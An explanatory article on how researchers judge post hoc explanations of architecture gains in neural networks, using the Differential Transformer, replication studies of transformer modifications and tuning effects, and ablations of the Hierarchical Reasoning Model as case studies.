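# Why changes to neural network architectures work: understanding and after-the-fact explanation

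## What it means to explain why a modification works

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training finds values for those numbers from data. People design the network's architecture, which determines what calculations it performs, in what order, and which results feed into which. Researchers often change an architecture by adding a layer, a connection or a gate (a *modification*), then train the changed and unchanged networks and compare them. If the changed network does better, the difference is the *gain*. Often nobody could have predicted the gain, and researchers propose a reason only after seeing it. Such a reason is a *post hoc explanation*.

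*Differential Transformer* (2024) changes the attention layers of language models, which are networks that predict the next word of a text. Attention layers set how much each earlier word counts toward the prediction. In the modified model, each attention layer computes two sets of these weightings and subtracts one from the other. With 1.4 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, the modified model reached a loss of 3.062 on text not used in training, compared with 3.087 for an ordinary model of the same size. Loss measures how wrong the predictions are, so lower is better. The paper attributes the improvement to noise cancelling. It argues that ordinary attention gives weight to irrelevant words, that both sets of weightings contain this same error, and that subtraction removes it, as noise-cancelling headphones remove background sound.

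The loss would be 3.062 whether or not that reason were true. Within eighteen months, researchers had proposed several others. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (Kong, Jang and Kwak, 2025) credits negative attention weights, less duplication inside the attention layers and smoother training. *Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the original group's revision, focuses on the size of attention's outputs. *NDT* (2026) proposes that the two sets of attention weights specialize in different aspects of the text and help by adding to each other, which is close to the opposite of cancelling. Some of these explanations could be true together, but the loss alone can't show which are true.

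### Layers, training and the transformer

A network passes its input through a series of *layers*. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The outputs are called *activations*. The nonlinear function is essential because, without it, two stacked layers are equivalent to one layer with different weights, as Hanada (2026) shows algebraically in the university lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists*.

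Training lowers the loss. Hanada compares it to a ball rolling on hilly ground in the dark, where the ball's position stands for the weights and its height for the loss. The ball rolls a little, stops, and rolls again until it ends up in a hollow. The slope under the ball is the *gradient*, which gives how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The *learning rate* sets how far the ball moves each time. Each weight θ becomes θ − ε·∂J/∂θ, where J is the loss and ε is the learning rate, and J is only guaranteed to go down if ε is small enough. In practice, the weights start from random values and each step uses a random batch of data, so two runs of the same network end at slightly different losses. This variation is called *seed noise*, and a gain smaller than it is not evidence that a modification works.

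A language model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next *token* (a word or piece of a word), averaged over the text. A gap of 0.025 means that the modified model gives each correct token about 2.5 percent more probability on average, and a passage of a hundred tokens about twelve times more.

The *transformer*, the basis of nearly all current language models, repeats a block made of two kinds of layer. The *attention* layer carries information between positions in the text. It turns every token into a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers, and compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Several of these calculations, called *heads*, run in parallel. The *feed-forward layer*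 then processes each position separately. Both the attention and feed-forward layers have a *residual connection*, which adds the layer's input to its output, giving x + f(x), and a *normalization layer*, which rescales activations, usually by their mean and spread.

Hanada defines each part and gives a reason for it: attention is almost linear, so the feed-forward layer adds the missing nonlinearity; the residual connection keeps the original input from getting lost among its relations with other words; and normalization makes training more efficient. Students learn the parts and the reasons together, but some of the reasons may have much better evidence than others.

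### Four questions in one

Asking why a modification works combines four questions: whether there is a gain, which component produces it, by what process, and why that process helps.

The gain of the differential transformer looks real. The 2024 paper compared it with the ordinary transformer at five sizes up to 13.1 billion parameters. According to its fitted curves, a 6.8-billion-parameter differential model performs as well as an ordinary one with 11 billion. Ye and colleagues report that the redesigned version's loss was 0.02 to 0.03 lower after a trillion tokens, in runs that were still going when they wrote. However, Kong and colleagues found that the 2024 design needed noticeably more computation and memory in practice than an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters.

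The paper gives more evidence than most about which component is responsible for the improvement. Its attention weights are softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ/√d) − λ·softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ/√d), where the Qs and Ks hold the queries and keys, d is their length and λ is a learned number. The design also adds a normalization layer after each head, so the subtraction is not the only change. The paper includes *ablation* tests, in which one component is removed or neutralized and the loss of performance is measured.

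| Network, 1.4 billion parameters | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 3.087 |
| Ordinary, half as many heads, each twice as wide | 3.088 |
| The same, with normalization after each head | 3.086 |
| Differential transformer | 3.062 |
| Differential, without normalization after each head | 3.122 |

Each variant has a single figure with no spread across random seeds, but the three ordinary networks landed within 0.002 of one another, so a difference of 0.025 is unlikely to be chance. *Differential Transformer* concludes that the gain comes from the subtraction and not from the normalization. The figures only show that the gain in this design required both, since subtraction alone did worse than no modification and normalization alone had no effect. The 2024 paper attributed the poor result of subtraction alone to unstable training without normalization. By 2026 the same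 group was blaming the normalization for instability, because it could magnify a head's output about ninetyfold on a text of 8,192 tokens. They changed λ and the width of the values, removed the normalization and still had the gain, so subtraction does not need normalization in every design.

Noise cancelling is an answer to the question about process. It identifies a *proposed cause*, meaning a quantity inside the network that the modification changes and that the gain depends on. Here that quantity is the attention given to irrelevant words. Why reducing it should improve predictions is a separate question. This attention does harm only if nothing later in the network removes it, and Kong and colleagues cite earlier work in which the matrices that process the values do some of that filtering in ordinary transformers.

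One can also answer the process question completely without learning anything general. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that the arithmetic of every activation and gradient is already a perfect account of any network. This account predicts the network's behaviour exactly but contains no principle that could be applied to another network.

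### The complaint of 2018

Machine learning researchers have been criticizing their own explanations for years. The best-known criticism is *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018), an essay for a debate workshop at a large machine learning conference. The last of the four habits it criticizes is loose terminology, and the other three directly concern explanations of why methods work.

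"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship", by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, lists presenting speculation as explanation among the faults of machine learning papers. Its main example is batch normalization, an early normalization layer. The inventors credited it with reducing "internal covariate shift", but never defined the term precisely enough to test the explanation, which later papers repeated as established fact. Steinhardt also gives an example from his own work, a published claim that high-dimensional data give an attacker more room, which he made without an experiment that varied the dimension. The essay accepts speculation that is clearly labeled. It praises the paper that introduced dropout, a training method that switches off random units, for keeping its long comparison with sexual reproduction in a section headed "Motivation", separate from the findings.

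Another habit is failing to identify the source of a gain. A paper may propose several changes when only one of them helps, and readers adopt them all. Sometimes none of them helps. The essay cites Melis and colleagues, who showed that a run of published architectural improvements came from better tuning of training settings, and that with equal tuning a network design almost unchanged since 1997 beat them all. Lipton and Steinhardt want more ablations, yet they call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method". Ablation can require too much computation, and checks of robustness or a close reading of a model's errors can teach as much. The differential transformer's careful ablations show why ablation isn't sufficient, since they neither support nor weaken the headphones explanation.

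They call the third habit "mathiness", a word they take from the economist Paul Romer for mathematics that impresses without clarifying. The paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method of adjusting weights during training, included a proof that the method converges on convex problems, roughly those whose loss surface is a single bowl. Neural networks do not have such surfaces, so Adam's success in practice did not depend on the proof, which other researchers later found to be wrong.

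Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge that a fast and sloppy literature may make more progress than a slow and clean one. The 2012 paper that set off the boom in image recognition combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them turned out to be unnecessary. Waiting for ablations might not have been worth it, given the size of the result and how expensive the experiments were. They argue, however, that in many cases the missing work is only a few extra days of experiments and some more careful writing. They suggest that authors ask themselves whether they would "rely on this explanation for making predictions".

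### Five kinds of evidence

A post hoc explanation can be true, so it should be judged by the evidence for it rather than by when it was proposed. Three kinds of evidence often come up in disputes over architecture. A *matched control* is a comparison network without the modification but with the same number of parameters, computation and tuning effort. An *intervention* changes the proposed cause directly and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. A *novel prediction* is a result that the explanation implies but that wasn't used to construct it.

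| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over a matched control | That the gain comes from the modification and not from extra size, computation or tuning | How the modification produces it |
| Ablation | That the network, as built, depends on the component | What the component does, or whether another would do as well |
| Measurement of the proposed cause | Whether the quantity changes in the way the explanation requires | That the gain depends on the quantity |
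| Intervention on the proposed cause | That the gain depends on the quantity | That no other cause contributes |
| Novel prediction | That the explanation holds beyond the results it was built on | That a rival with the same prediction is false |

Measurements are most decisive when they contradict an explanation. The 2024 paper measured stray attention in a test where the model had to find a fact in a long text. When the fact was at the end, ordinary attention gave it a weight of 0.09 and the irrelevant material 0.49, while differential attention gave them 0.40 and 0.01. These results fit the noise-cancelling explanation well. Kong and colleagues then trained their own copy of the network, since the original trained weights were not public, and their measurements supported part of the explanation. The two sets of attention weights agree far more on unimportant words than on the most important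 ones, so subtracting one set from the other does cancel something they share. But their measurements contradicted the 2024 paper's claim that the resulting attention is sparse, with most weights near zero. Outside the lowest layers, the differential network had fewer attention weights near zero than an ordinary transformer, and a substantial share of its weights were negative.

A measurement that agrees with an explanation does little to show that the explanation is right. Jeffares and van der Schaar illustrate this with a deliberately silly theory about prime numbers. They rounded the parameters of networks from published examples of double descent and grokking, then counted the primes. In double descent, a network's errors on new data fall, rise and fall again as the network grows. In grokking, performance on new data jumps long after the network has mastered its training data. In both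 cases, the number of primes tracked performance on new data. Nobody believes that the primes cause these effects, and adjusting their number would not help anyone design a better network.

An intervention would quickly show that the prime-number theory is false, provided it was compared with a control. The control is needed because almost any disturbance inside a network changes its output. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which deals with claims about how language models explain their own answers, therefore requires a matched null, a second intervention made by the same procedure at the same place but without the specific content under test. Only the difference between the two effects counts as evidence. The place must also be fixed in advance, since trying one layer after another until something works can turn up an effect by chance.

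Ye and colleagues come close to an intervention in their 2026 account. Softmax weights are positive and add up to one, so if the values are uncorrelated and of size one, the size of an ordinary head's output ranges from 1/√n, when attention spreads evenly over n tokens, to 1, when it settles on a single token. Subtraction, with a λ between zero and one computed for each token, extends the range down to zero, and the group consider that lower limit particularly important. The loss rose when they removed λ, a change that makes the output very small at the start of training, and when they let λ grow without limit. These results are consistent with the idea that output size matters. But both experiments changed the architecture as well as the output size, so they fall somewhere between ablation and intervention and do not isolate the effect of the lower limit.

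Philosophers disagree about whether predicting a result supports a theory more than accommodating a known one, but prediction has a practical advantage because nobody can fit an explanation to a result that does not exist yet. Rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position, are an example. Many researchers believed that they help by weakening the links between distant words. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) argue that this is unlikely to be the core reason. They found that Gemma 7B, a Google language model, uses the fastest rotations to attend to particular positions, and they suspect that the slowest carry meaning. They then proposed a change to the encoding that addressed problems they had identified, and it improved performance.

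Kong and colleagues tried something similar with the differential transformer. They designed an addition to already trained models, meant to bring the same benefits. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it raised the average score over eleven tests by 4.0 points, while other methods of further training on the same data raised it by 1.0 to 1.7. About nine tenths of the 4.0-point rise comes from two of the tests. The addition subtracts from the output of attention and leaves every attention weight positive, so its success is weak evidence about whether negative weights caused the original gain.

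## Transformer modifications whose gains did not carry over

A modified network can score better because its inventors tuned it more, because it had a lucky run or because of some detail in the code. A post hoc explanation of why the modification works would then be wrong, because the modification didn't cause the gain. Researchers have checked for this by rebuilding published designs and comparing them under the same conditions, and many of the gains shrank or disappeared.

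### An old network with better settings

Lipton and Steinhardt's example of gains from tuning concerns the LSTM, a 1997 network that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared it with two 2016 designs that had better published results. One, the recurrent highway network, updates its memory in several steps per word. The other, NAS, came from an automated search through thousands of candidates.

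They gave all three the same parameter budgets and let an automatic tuner choose the learning rate, dropout and a few other settings. Tuning one LSTM took about 1,500 training runs. The table shows perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text.

| Network | Best earlier published perplexity | After equal tuning, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
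| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 62.4 (54 million) | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first as its perplexity fell by 10.7, compared with about 3 for each of its rivals. Melis and colleagues suspect that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more than others had tuned the LSTM, an imbalance they call "nearly unavoidable during model development". Retraining with new seeds changed perplexity by about 0.4, and they treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable, so the LSTM's lead of 1.4 over NAS is probably real on this text. But on a third dataset, where the networks predicted single characters, the LSTM and the highway network tied.

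Settings could matter more than architecture. On Wikitext-2, a one-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters scored 76.3 with settings tuned for Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned for Wikitext-2. That difference of 10.4 is larger than the widest gap between the three tuned architectures at that size, 9.7.

### How unequal tuning creates a gain

Suppose two networks are identical, but researchers believe that one of them contains an improvement. They try the ordinary network at 3 settings and the "improved" one at 50, then report the lowest loss of each. Suppose also that all the settings are equally good, so that runs differ only by seed noise, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The lowest of n losses then lies, on average, e(n)·σ below the mean, where

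e(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. This gives e(3) = 0.85 and e(50) = 2.25, so the expected gap is 1.40σ. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) puts σ at 0.0082 for a language model with 300 million parameters, estimated from five runs. The expected gain is therefore 0.0115, nearly half of the 0.025 reported for the differential transformer, and it comes from nothing at all. Each of the 53 runs is equally likely to be the best, so the "improved" network wins with probability 50/53, or 94 percent.

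Retraining both winners with fresh seeds would expose this gain as luck, because they would tie on average. But real settings differ in quality. Suppose that quality has a standard deviation of 0.02, a figure chosen only for illustration. The combined spread is then √(0.0082² + 0.02²) = 0.0216, and the expected gap grows to 0.030. Fresh seeds remove only the part of the gap that was luck. The settings account for about 86 percent of the variance, so a gap of about 0.026 would remain until the tuning was equal, however many seeds the researchers ran.

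Melis and colleagues checked how much of their own results was due to luck. Their best runs were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. If all 1,500 settings had been equally good, luck alone would have made the best run about 3.4 standard deviations better than average. The actual gap was smaller, probably because most trials used settings too poor to win by luck.

### Some fifty variants in one codebase

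Another way to treat networks equally is to give them all the same settings and tune none of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) did this at Google with about fifty variants of the transformer. They rebuilt all of them in one codebase, starting from a baseline with 223 million parameters, and in nearly every case kept either the parameter count or the computation close to the baseline's. They trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens. They also did five shorter runs per variant to measure how much results varied with the random seed, which was about 0.005 for the baseline. They then trained the networks further on language understanding, summarization and question answering, and separately trained each design from scratch to translate English into German.

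Of the 51 variants in their results, 15 finished with a lower loss than the baseline. The table gives a selection.

| Variant | What changes | Parameters (millions) | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 223 | 1.838 |
| SwiGLU | A gated linear unit in the feed-forward layer | 223 | 1.789 |
| RMS normalization | A simpler normalization layer | 223 | 1.821 |
| Switch Transformer | Many feed-forward layers, of which each token uses one | 1,100 | 1.758 |
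| Evolved Transformer | A design found by automated search | 217 | 1.863 |
| Transparent attention | Extra weighted residual connections | 223 | 1.874 |
| Universal Transformer | One block applied over and over | 84 | 2.053 |

Most of the changes that helped were either small, such as gated linear units, or made the network larger or slower. Others had originated in the same codebase, including the Switch Transformer and some versions of the Synthesizer, which adds learned attention patterns. Results could also depend on the task. Transparent attention did slightly better than the baseline at translation but scored about 54 on the language understanding tests, compared with about 72 for the baseline.

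Narang and colleagues considered five reasons why so many published gains had disappeared. They doubted that their tasks were unusual, or that their code was, since an inventor of the transformer had written it. To check for mistakes in their reimplementations, they wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the versions were correct. The two remaining reasons were poor tuning and the one they conjectured, that gains often depend on implementation details and don't transfer to other code or tasks.

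They tested whether poor tuning explained the result by trying 25 new configurations of the Universal Transformer, whose loss after the short runs was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. Two configurations did better than the original settings, and the best reached 2.265, still above the baseline. Those two made the network slightly larger and cut the number of repetitions from 16 to 2, which removes most of what made the design different.

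One case study can't rule out that the fixed settings hurt the performance of the other fifty modifications. Those settings came from work on the ordinary transformer, so they may have favoured it, just as earlier inventors' tuning had favoured their own designs. Narang and colleagues switched to a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights) for a few variants that did badly with the standard one. They reply that a useful modification should work without special settings. That is a reasonable requirement when choosing a design, but a modification that needs special settings may still bring a gain. Their conjecture therefore rests mainly on ruling out other explanations, plus the suggestive fact that several of the successful modifications came from their own codebase.

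### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found an implementation detail of the kind the conjecture requires, although it studied optimizers rather than architectures. Sophia's inventors had reported that their optimizer trained language models twice as fast as AdamW, the standard one. They had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which greatly lowered AdamW's best learning rate. With full shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion parameters.

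Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately. Papers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times for many of these optimizers, often compared with AdamW using a training recipe copied from GPT-3. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. Compared with tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times faster, and at 1.2 billion parameters the speedup from the best ones had shrunk to about 1.1 times. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes that the speedup shrinks as models grow.

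Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the Google comparison with 19 other modifications and a baseline of 1.2 billion parameters, again without separate tuning. They measured average accuracy on 12 benchmarks, which had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points across three baseline runs. Six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false success is 62 percent, so they applied a stricter test, and only two modifications passed. One of them, HybridNorm, which rearranges the normalization layers, failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds.

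The differential transformer scored half a point below the baseline, a difference too small to pass the stricter test. Zhao and colleagues ran it only once, with borrowed settings, and measured accuracy, whereas its inventors had mostly measured loss. The result therefore doesn't refute the inventors' findings, but it does suggest that the gain may not always appear when someone else builds the network. Zhao and colleagues also rebuilt some designs only in part. Their version of hyper-connections, a replacement for the residual connection, left out the mixing of each layer's inputs because their code gave no access to it, so its poor score is weak evidence about the original.

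Tuning doesn't explain every gain. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) compared an automated search that could only tune the settings with one that could also change the architecture. On ordinary text, architecture accounted for 81 percent of the improvement. On strings that describe molecules, tuning alone did better than the full search.

Two networks with the same settings and random seed may still start with different weights. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed part of the attention calculation to estimate how much it changed the benefit of one way of preparing the data. They kept the same random seed, but the removal changed the order in which random numbers were drawn, so 53 of the 140 blocks of weights that the two networks shared started with different values. When the researchers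 copied the starting values across, the estimate went from −0.69 to +0.07. The smaller network still performed worse overall.

### Gains that appear only in larger tests

A gain that is absent from one test may be real in another, as Zhao and colleagues' own results at 3 billion parameters suggest. They retrained seven modifications that had scored above the baseline at the smaller size, two of them by less than twice the seed noise. All seven beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, and the largest gain came from one of those two. They compared all seven with the same single baseline run, so if that run scored low by chance, every gain would be inflated. It would have had to score very low to explain the results, though, since even the smallest gain is more than four times the noise measured at 1.2 billion parameters.

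Canon layers are a better-controlled example. A Canon layer takes a weighted sum of the activations of each token and the three before it, and adds the result to that token's activations. An earlier paper in the series that introduced them, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), trained networks with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and found that benchmark accuracy varied enough across eight random seeds to hide most differences between architectures. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, then trained networks of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens, with learning rates tuned both with and without Canon layers. The networks with Canon layers did better in all eight matched comparisons, by 0.8 to 1.5 points at the best learning rates. If Canon layers had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 256.

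Experiments on artificial tasks, with networks below 100 million parameters, had already shown the benefit of Canon layers, so the large runs confirmed a prediction. They don't completely isolate the layers' effect, because the modified networks also used a reduced form of rotary position encoding. The large runs also used better training text than the smaller tests, so scale was not the only difference. Each of the largest runs cost about $100,000, so few groups can repeat the work. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeating runs with independent seeds is uncommon in comparisons of this size.

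Some gains may grow with scale. Suppose that, above a floor that neither design can get below, the old design's loss falls as a·C^(−α) with computation C, and the new design's as b·C^(−β). Setting the two equal shows that the old design needs

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

times as much computation as the new one to reach the same loss. If α and β are equal, this factor is the same at every scale. If β is larger, it grows with C, and a small experiment will understate it or even show a loss.

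Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured both patterns. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By contrast, undoing four later refinements of the transformer, including its normalization and position encoding, increased the computation needed by about the same factor at every scale. Their networks had at most 29 million parameters, so their figures for modern models are extrapolations. They tuned learning rates for both designs but acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might exist and could change the result. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on scaling LSTMs, so the problem that Melis and colleagues found may still affect this comparison.

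Experiments can separate these possibilities. A gain that comes from unequal tuning should vanish when both designs get the same number of trials. A gain that depends on the codebase should survive equal tuning in the original code. Researchers can then swap details one at a time until it disappears, as with Sophia's data shuffling. If a gain depends on scale, training both designs at several sizes should show that they improve at different rates as size increases.

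Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, have proposed a public procedure for comparing designs across scale. It trains each design at five budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, and fits a curve of loss against computation. The version that needs the least computation reuses the baseline's settings, which could handicap a new design, but the most thorough version tunes the new design as well. The procedure then trains billion-parameter models for longer to test whether the gain lasts. Contributors must also record their failed trials, so a reader could see whether one design had 3 attempts and the other 50. For the two baselines fitted so far, the curves differ from the best measured losses by about 0.2 percent on average. On a loss of 3 that is 0.006, so the curves alone could not show whether a gain of that size is real.

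## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: a real gain credited to the wrong part

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a small network that solves grid puzzles. Its inventors credited its high scores to a design modelled on the brain. Other researchers confirmed that the network performs well, but when they swapped out its parts one at a time, they found that most of the gain came from repeatedly refining its answers during training.

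Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, tested HRM, a network with 27 million parameters, on three kinds of puzzle. The best known is ARC-AGI-1, a set of tasks with coloured grids. Each task gives two or three pairs of grids, before and after an unstated transformation, and the solver has two attempts at applying it to a new grid. HRM solved 40.3 percent of the public evaluation tasks, compared with 34.5 percent for o3-mini-high, a much larger OpenAI language model. It also solved 55 percent of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, after training on only 1,000 of them. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored 21.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and solved almost none of the Sudokus.

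### Two modules inside a loop

HRM contains two modules, each a four-layer transformer with its own *state*, a list of numbers for every cell of the grid. The fast module, L, updates its state z_L several times for each update that the slow module, H, makes to z_H:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), repeated T times, then z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L),

where x is the puzzle. In practice T is 2 and the whole cycle runs twice, so one pass through the model consists of the updates L, L, H, L, L, H. An output layer then turns z_H into an answer.

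The model repeats this whole process in an outer loop of up to 16 passes, starting each pass from the states in which the last one ended so that it can refine its answer. During training, each pass has its own loss and weight update, a procedure known as deep supervision. A learned halting signal estimates whether the answer is already correct and determines when the model moves on to another puzzle.

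For ARC-AGI-1, Wang and colleagues also made 1,000 variants of each task by rotating, flipping, shifting and recolouring the grids. The model answers all the variants, and the two most common answers become its two attempts. Each puzzle has an identifier, which the model converts into a learned list of numbers. When HRM solves a test grid, it receives that grid and the identifier but not the example pairs, so it has to learn each task's transformation during training. The training data includes the example pairs of the evaluation tasks but not their test answers.

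### The case for the brain

Wang and colleagues' explanation starts from a real problem. When a network applies the same layers repeatedly, its state tends to change less each time, until further steps do almost nothing. They argue that slower high-level areas of the brain guide faster low-level ones, and HRM copies this arrangement. Whenever L settles, an update from H gives it a new context and its state starts changing again, which they call "hierarchical convergence". Their measurements agree with this explanation. In an ordinary recurrent network the changes quickly shrank towards zero, while in HRM the changes to L's state jumped after each update from H.

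They also compared HRM with the cortex of mice, using the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where each λ is the variance of the activity along one independent direction. If activity varies equally along k directions and not at all along others, the ratio is k. In mice it is higher in areas further from the senses. In an HRM trained on Sudoku it was 89.95 for H and 30.22 for L, about three to one, compared with a ratio of about 2.25 in mouse cortex. In an untrained HRM, the two modules had nearly equal values, 40.75 and 42.09, so the difference came from training and not from the wiring.

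That is more evidence than most architecture papers offer for their explanations, but none of it shows that the gain depends on the difference between the modules. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence "is correlational" and that they had not tested it by intervention. The difference may also have a less interesting explanation. The model reads its answer from H's state, so that state may need more directions simply because a hundred puzzles have a hundred different answers. H's participation ratio rose as they included more puzzles, while L's stayed about the same, but either explanation would lead to that result.

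Their comparison with the ordinary transformer also could not show what caused the rise from 21.0 to 40.3 percent, because they replaced the transformer with the H and L modules and added the halting loop at the same time.

### Swapping the parts

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published its own analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, in August 2025. The foundation first tested HRM on 100 hidden tasks, where the model scored 32 percent. It gives the claimed score on the 400 public tasks as 41 percent. The two sets may differ in difficulty, and with so few tasks the difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 9-point drop is weak evidence of overfitting. ARC Prize would have expected a badly overfitted model to score about 10 percent or less. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2 percent, which the foundation did not consider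 meaningful progress.

The analysts then replaced the H and L modules with an ordinary transformer of equal size and kept everything else, including the outer loop. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. In a separate experiment, they kept the modules and changed the maximum number of passes during training. Going from one pass to two, which allows a single refinement, added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score.

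Together, these experiments test the combinations that the original comparison left out. The table uses figures from the analysis, as quoted in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), and the score that Wang and colleagues reported for a transformer without the loop.

| Core of the model | Score without refinement | Score with refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 21.0% | 35.7% |
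| H and L modules | 19% | 39.0% |

Refinement adds about 15 points to the transformer and 20 to HRM. The modules add about 3 points, and only when the refinement loop is present. The 2-point deficit in the first column means little because the 21.0 comes from a different group's training run, but the analysts also found the two designs about equal with a single pass.

ARC Prize notes that, in the transformer comparison, nobody tuned the transformer's settings and HRM used more computation despite having the same number of parameters. Both differences favour HRM, so the hierarchy may contribute even less than the table suggests. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, reached a similar result by removing H and giving all eight layers to L. Their simplified model performed as well as the original or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours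 21 minutes.

The loop might help by giving the model more time to work on a puzzle or by producing better weights. To separate the two, the analysts trained a model with up to 16 passes and tested it with only one. It scored over 15 points more than a model trained with one pass, even though both did the same amount of computation on each test puzzle. Most of the benefit therefore came from better weights. The halting signal mattered much less, since models that used it in training scored within a few points of a model that always ran 16 passes.

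ARC Prize also tested the effect of the training data. HRM had trained on 960 tasks, 400 of them evaluation tasks. Without the other 560, its score fell from 41 to 31 percent. Most of the model's ability therefore came from learning each evaluation task from its own examples, with a limited contribution from the other tasks. This experiment doesn't remove all transfer, because training on one of the 400 tasks could still improve results on another. A stricter version would train a separate model for every task. ARC Prize did not have time to run it, but guessed that the score would be close to the 21 percent that Liao and Gu had reached by training a different network that way.

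The variants mattered too, though 300 per task did almost as well as 1,000, and 30 came within 4 percent of the best result. Training on more variants helped more than using more votes at the end.

ARC Prize did not establish how much the puzzle identifiers contribute. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested this in a successor to HRM that also uses them. The model solved 40 percent of the tasks with the correct identifiers and none with random or blank ones. This result applies only to the model as built. It still limits what anyone should conclude from the word "reasoning" in HRM's name, because a model of this kind cannot attempt a new task until it has trained on that task's examples.

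### A smaller model without the hierarchy

Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced HRM's successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), two months after the ARC Prize analysis. TRM replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network and has 5 to 7 million parameters, depending on the task. Its accuracy was 87.4 percent on Sudoku-Extreme, compared with HRM's 55.0, and 44.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1, compared with HRM's 40.3.

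Jolicoeur-Martineau criticized the original paper for relying on biology and lacking an ablation table, and offered a simpler account of the two states. H's state is the current answer, which the output layer can decode at any time, and L's state is working memory. The same small network updates both, and the two updates are distinguished by whether the puzzle x is among the inputs, since x is included only when updating the working memory.

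| Version of the Tiny Recursive Model | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| Full model | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the two updates | 82.4% |
| Four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| HRM's shortcut for calculating gradients | 56.5% |

The largest loss comes from restoring a part of HRM that Wang and colleagues had defended partly on biological grounds. Calculating an exact gradient through many repeated updates requires the computer to store every intermediate state, which they consider implausible in a brain. HRM avoids this by using only the last update of each module. If the state has stopped changing, the exact gradient is

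(I − J)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ = (I + J + J² + …) · ∂F/∂θ,

where F is the update, θ the weights and J the derivative of the update with respect to the state. HRM keeps only the first term, I. But the derivation requires a state that has settled, and Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that HRM makes only four updates in a pass before applying the shortcut. In TRM, gradients flow through a full cycle of seven updates, and no such assumption is necessary.

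Some of the smaller differences in the table are less certain. The version with separate networks also had twice as many parameters, and more parameters led to overfitting on this small dataset. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, later compared shared and separate modules with equal parameter counts. Separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting Conway's Game of Life, while a shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. These results support the paper's conclusion that hierarchy isn't necessary, but matching the parameter counts also reversed the Sudoku result that had seemed to count against separate modules.

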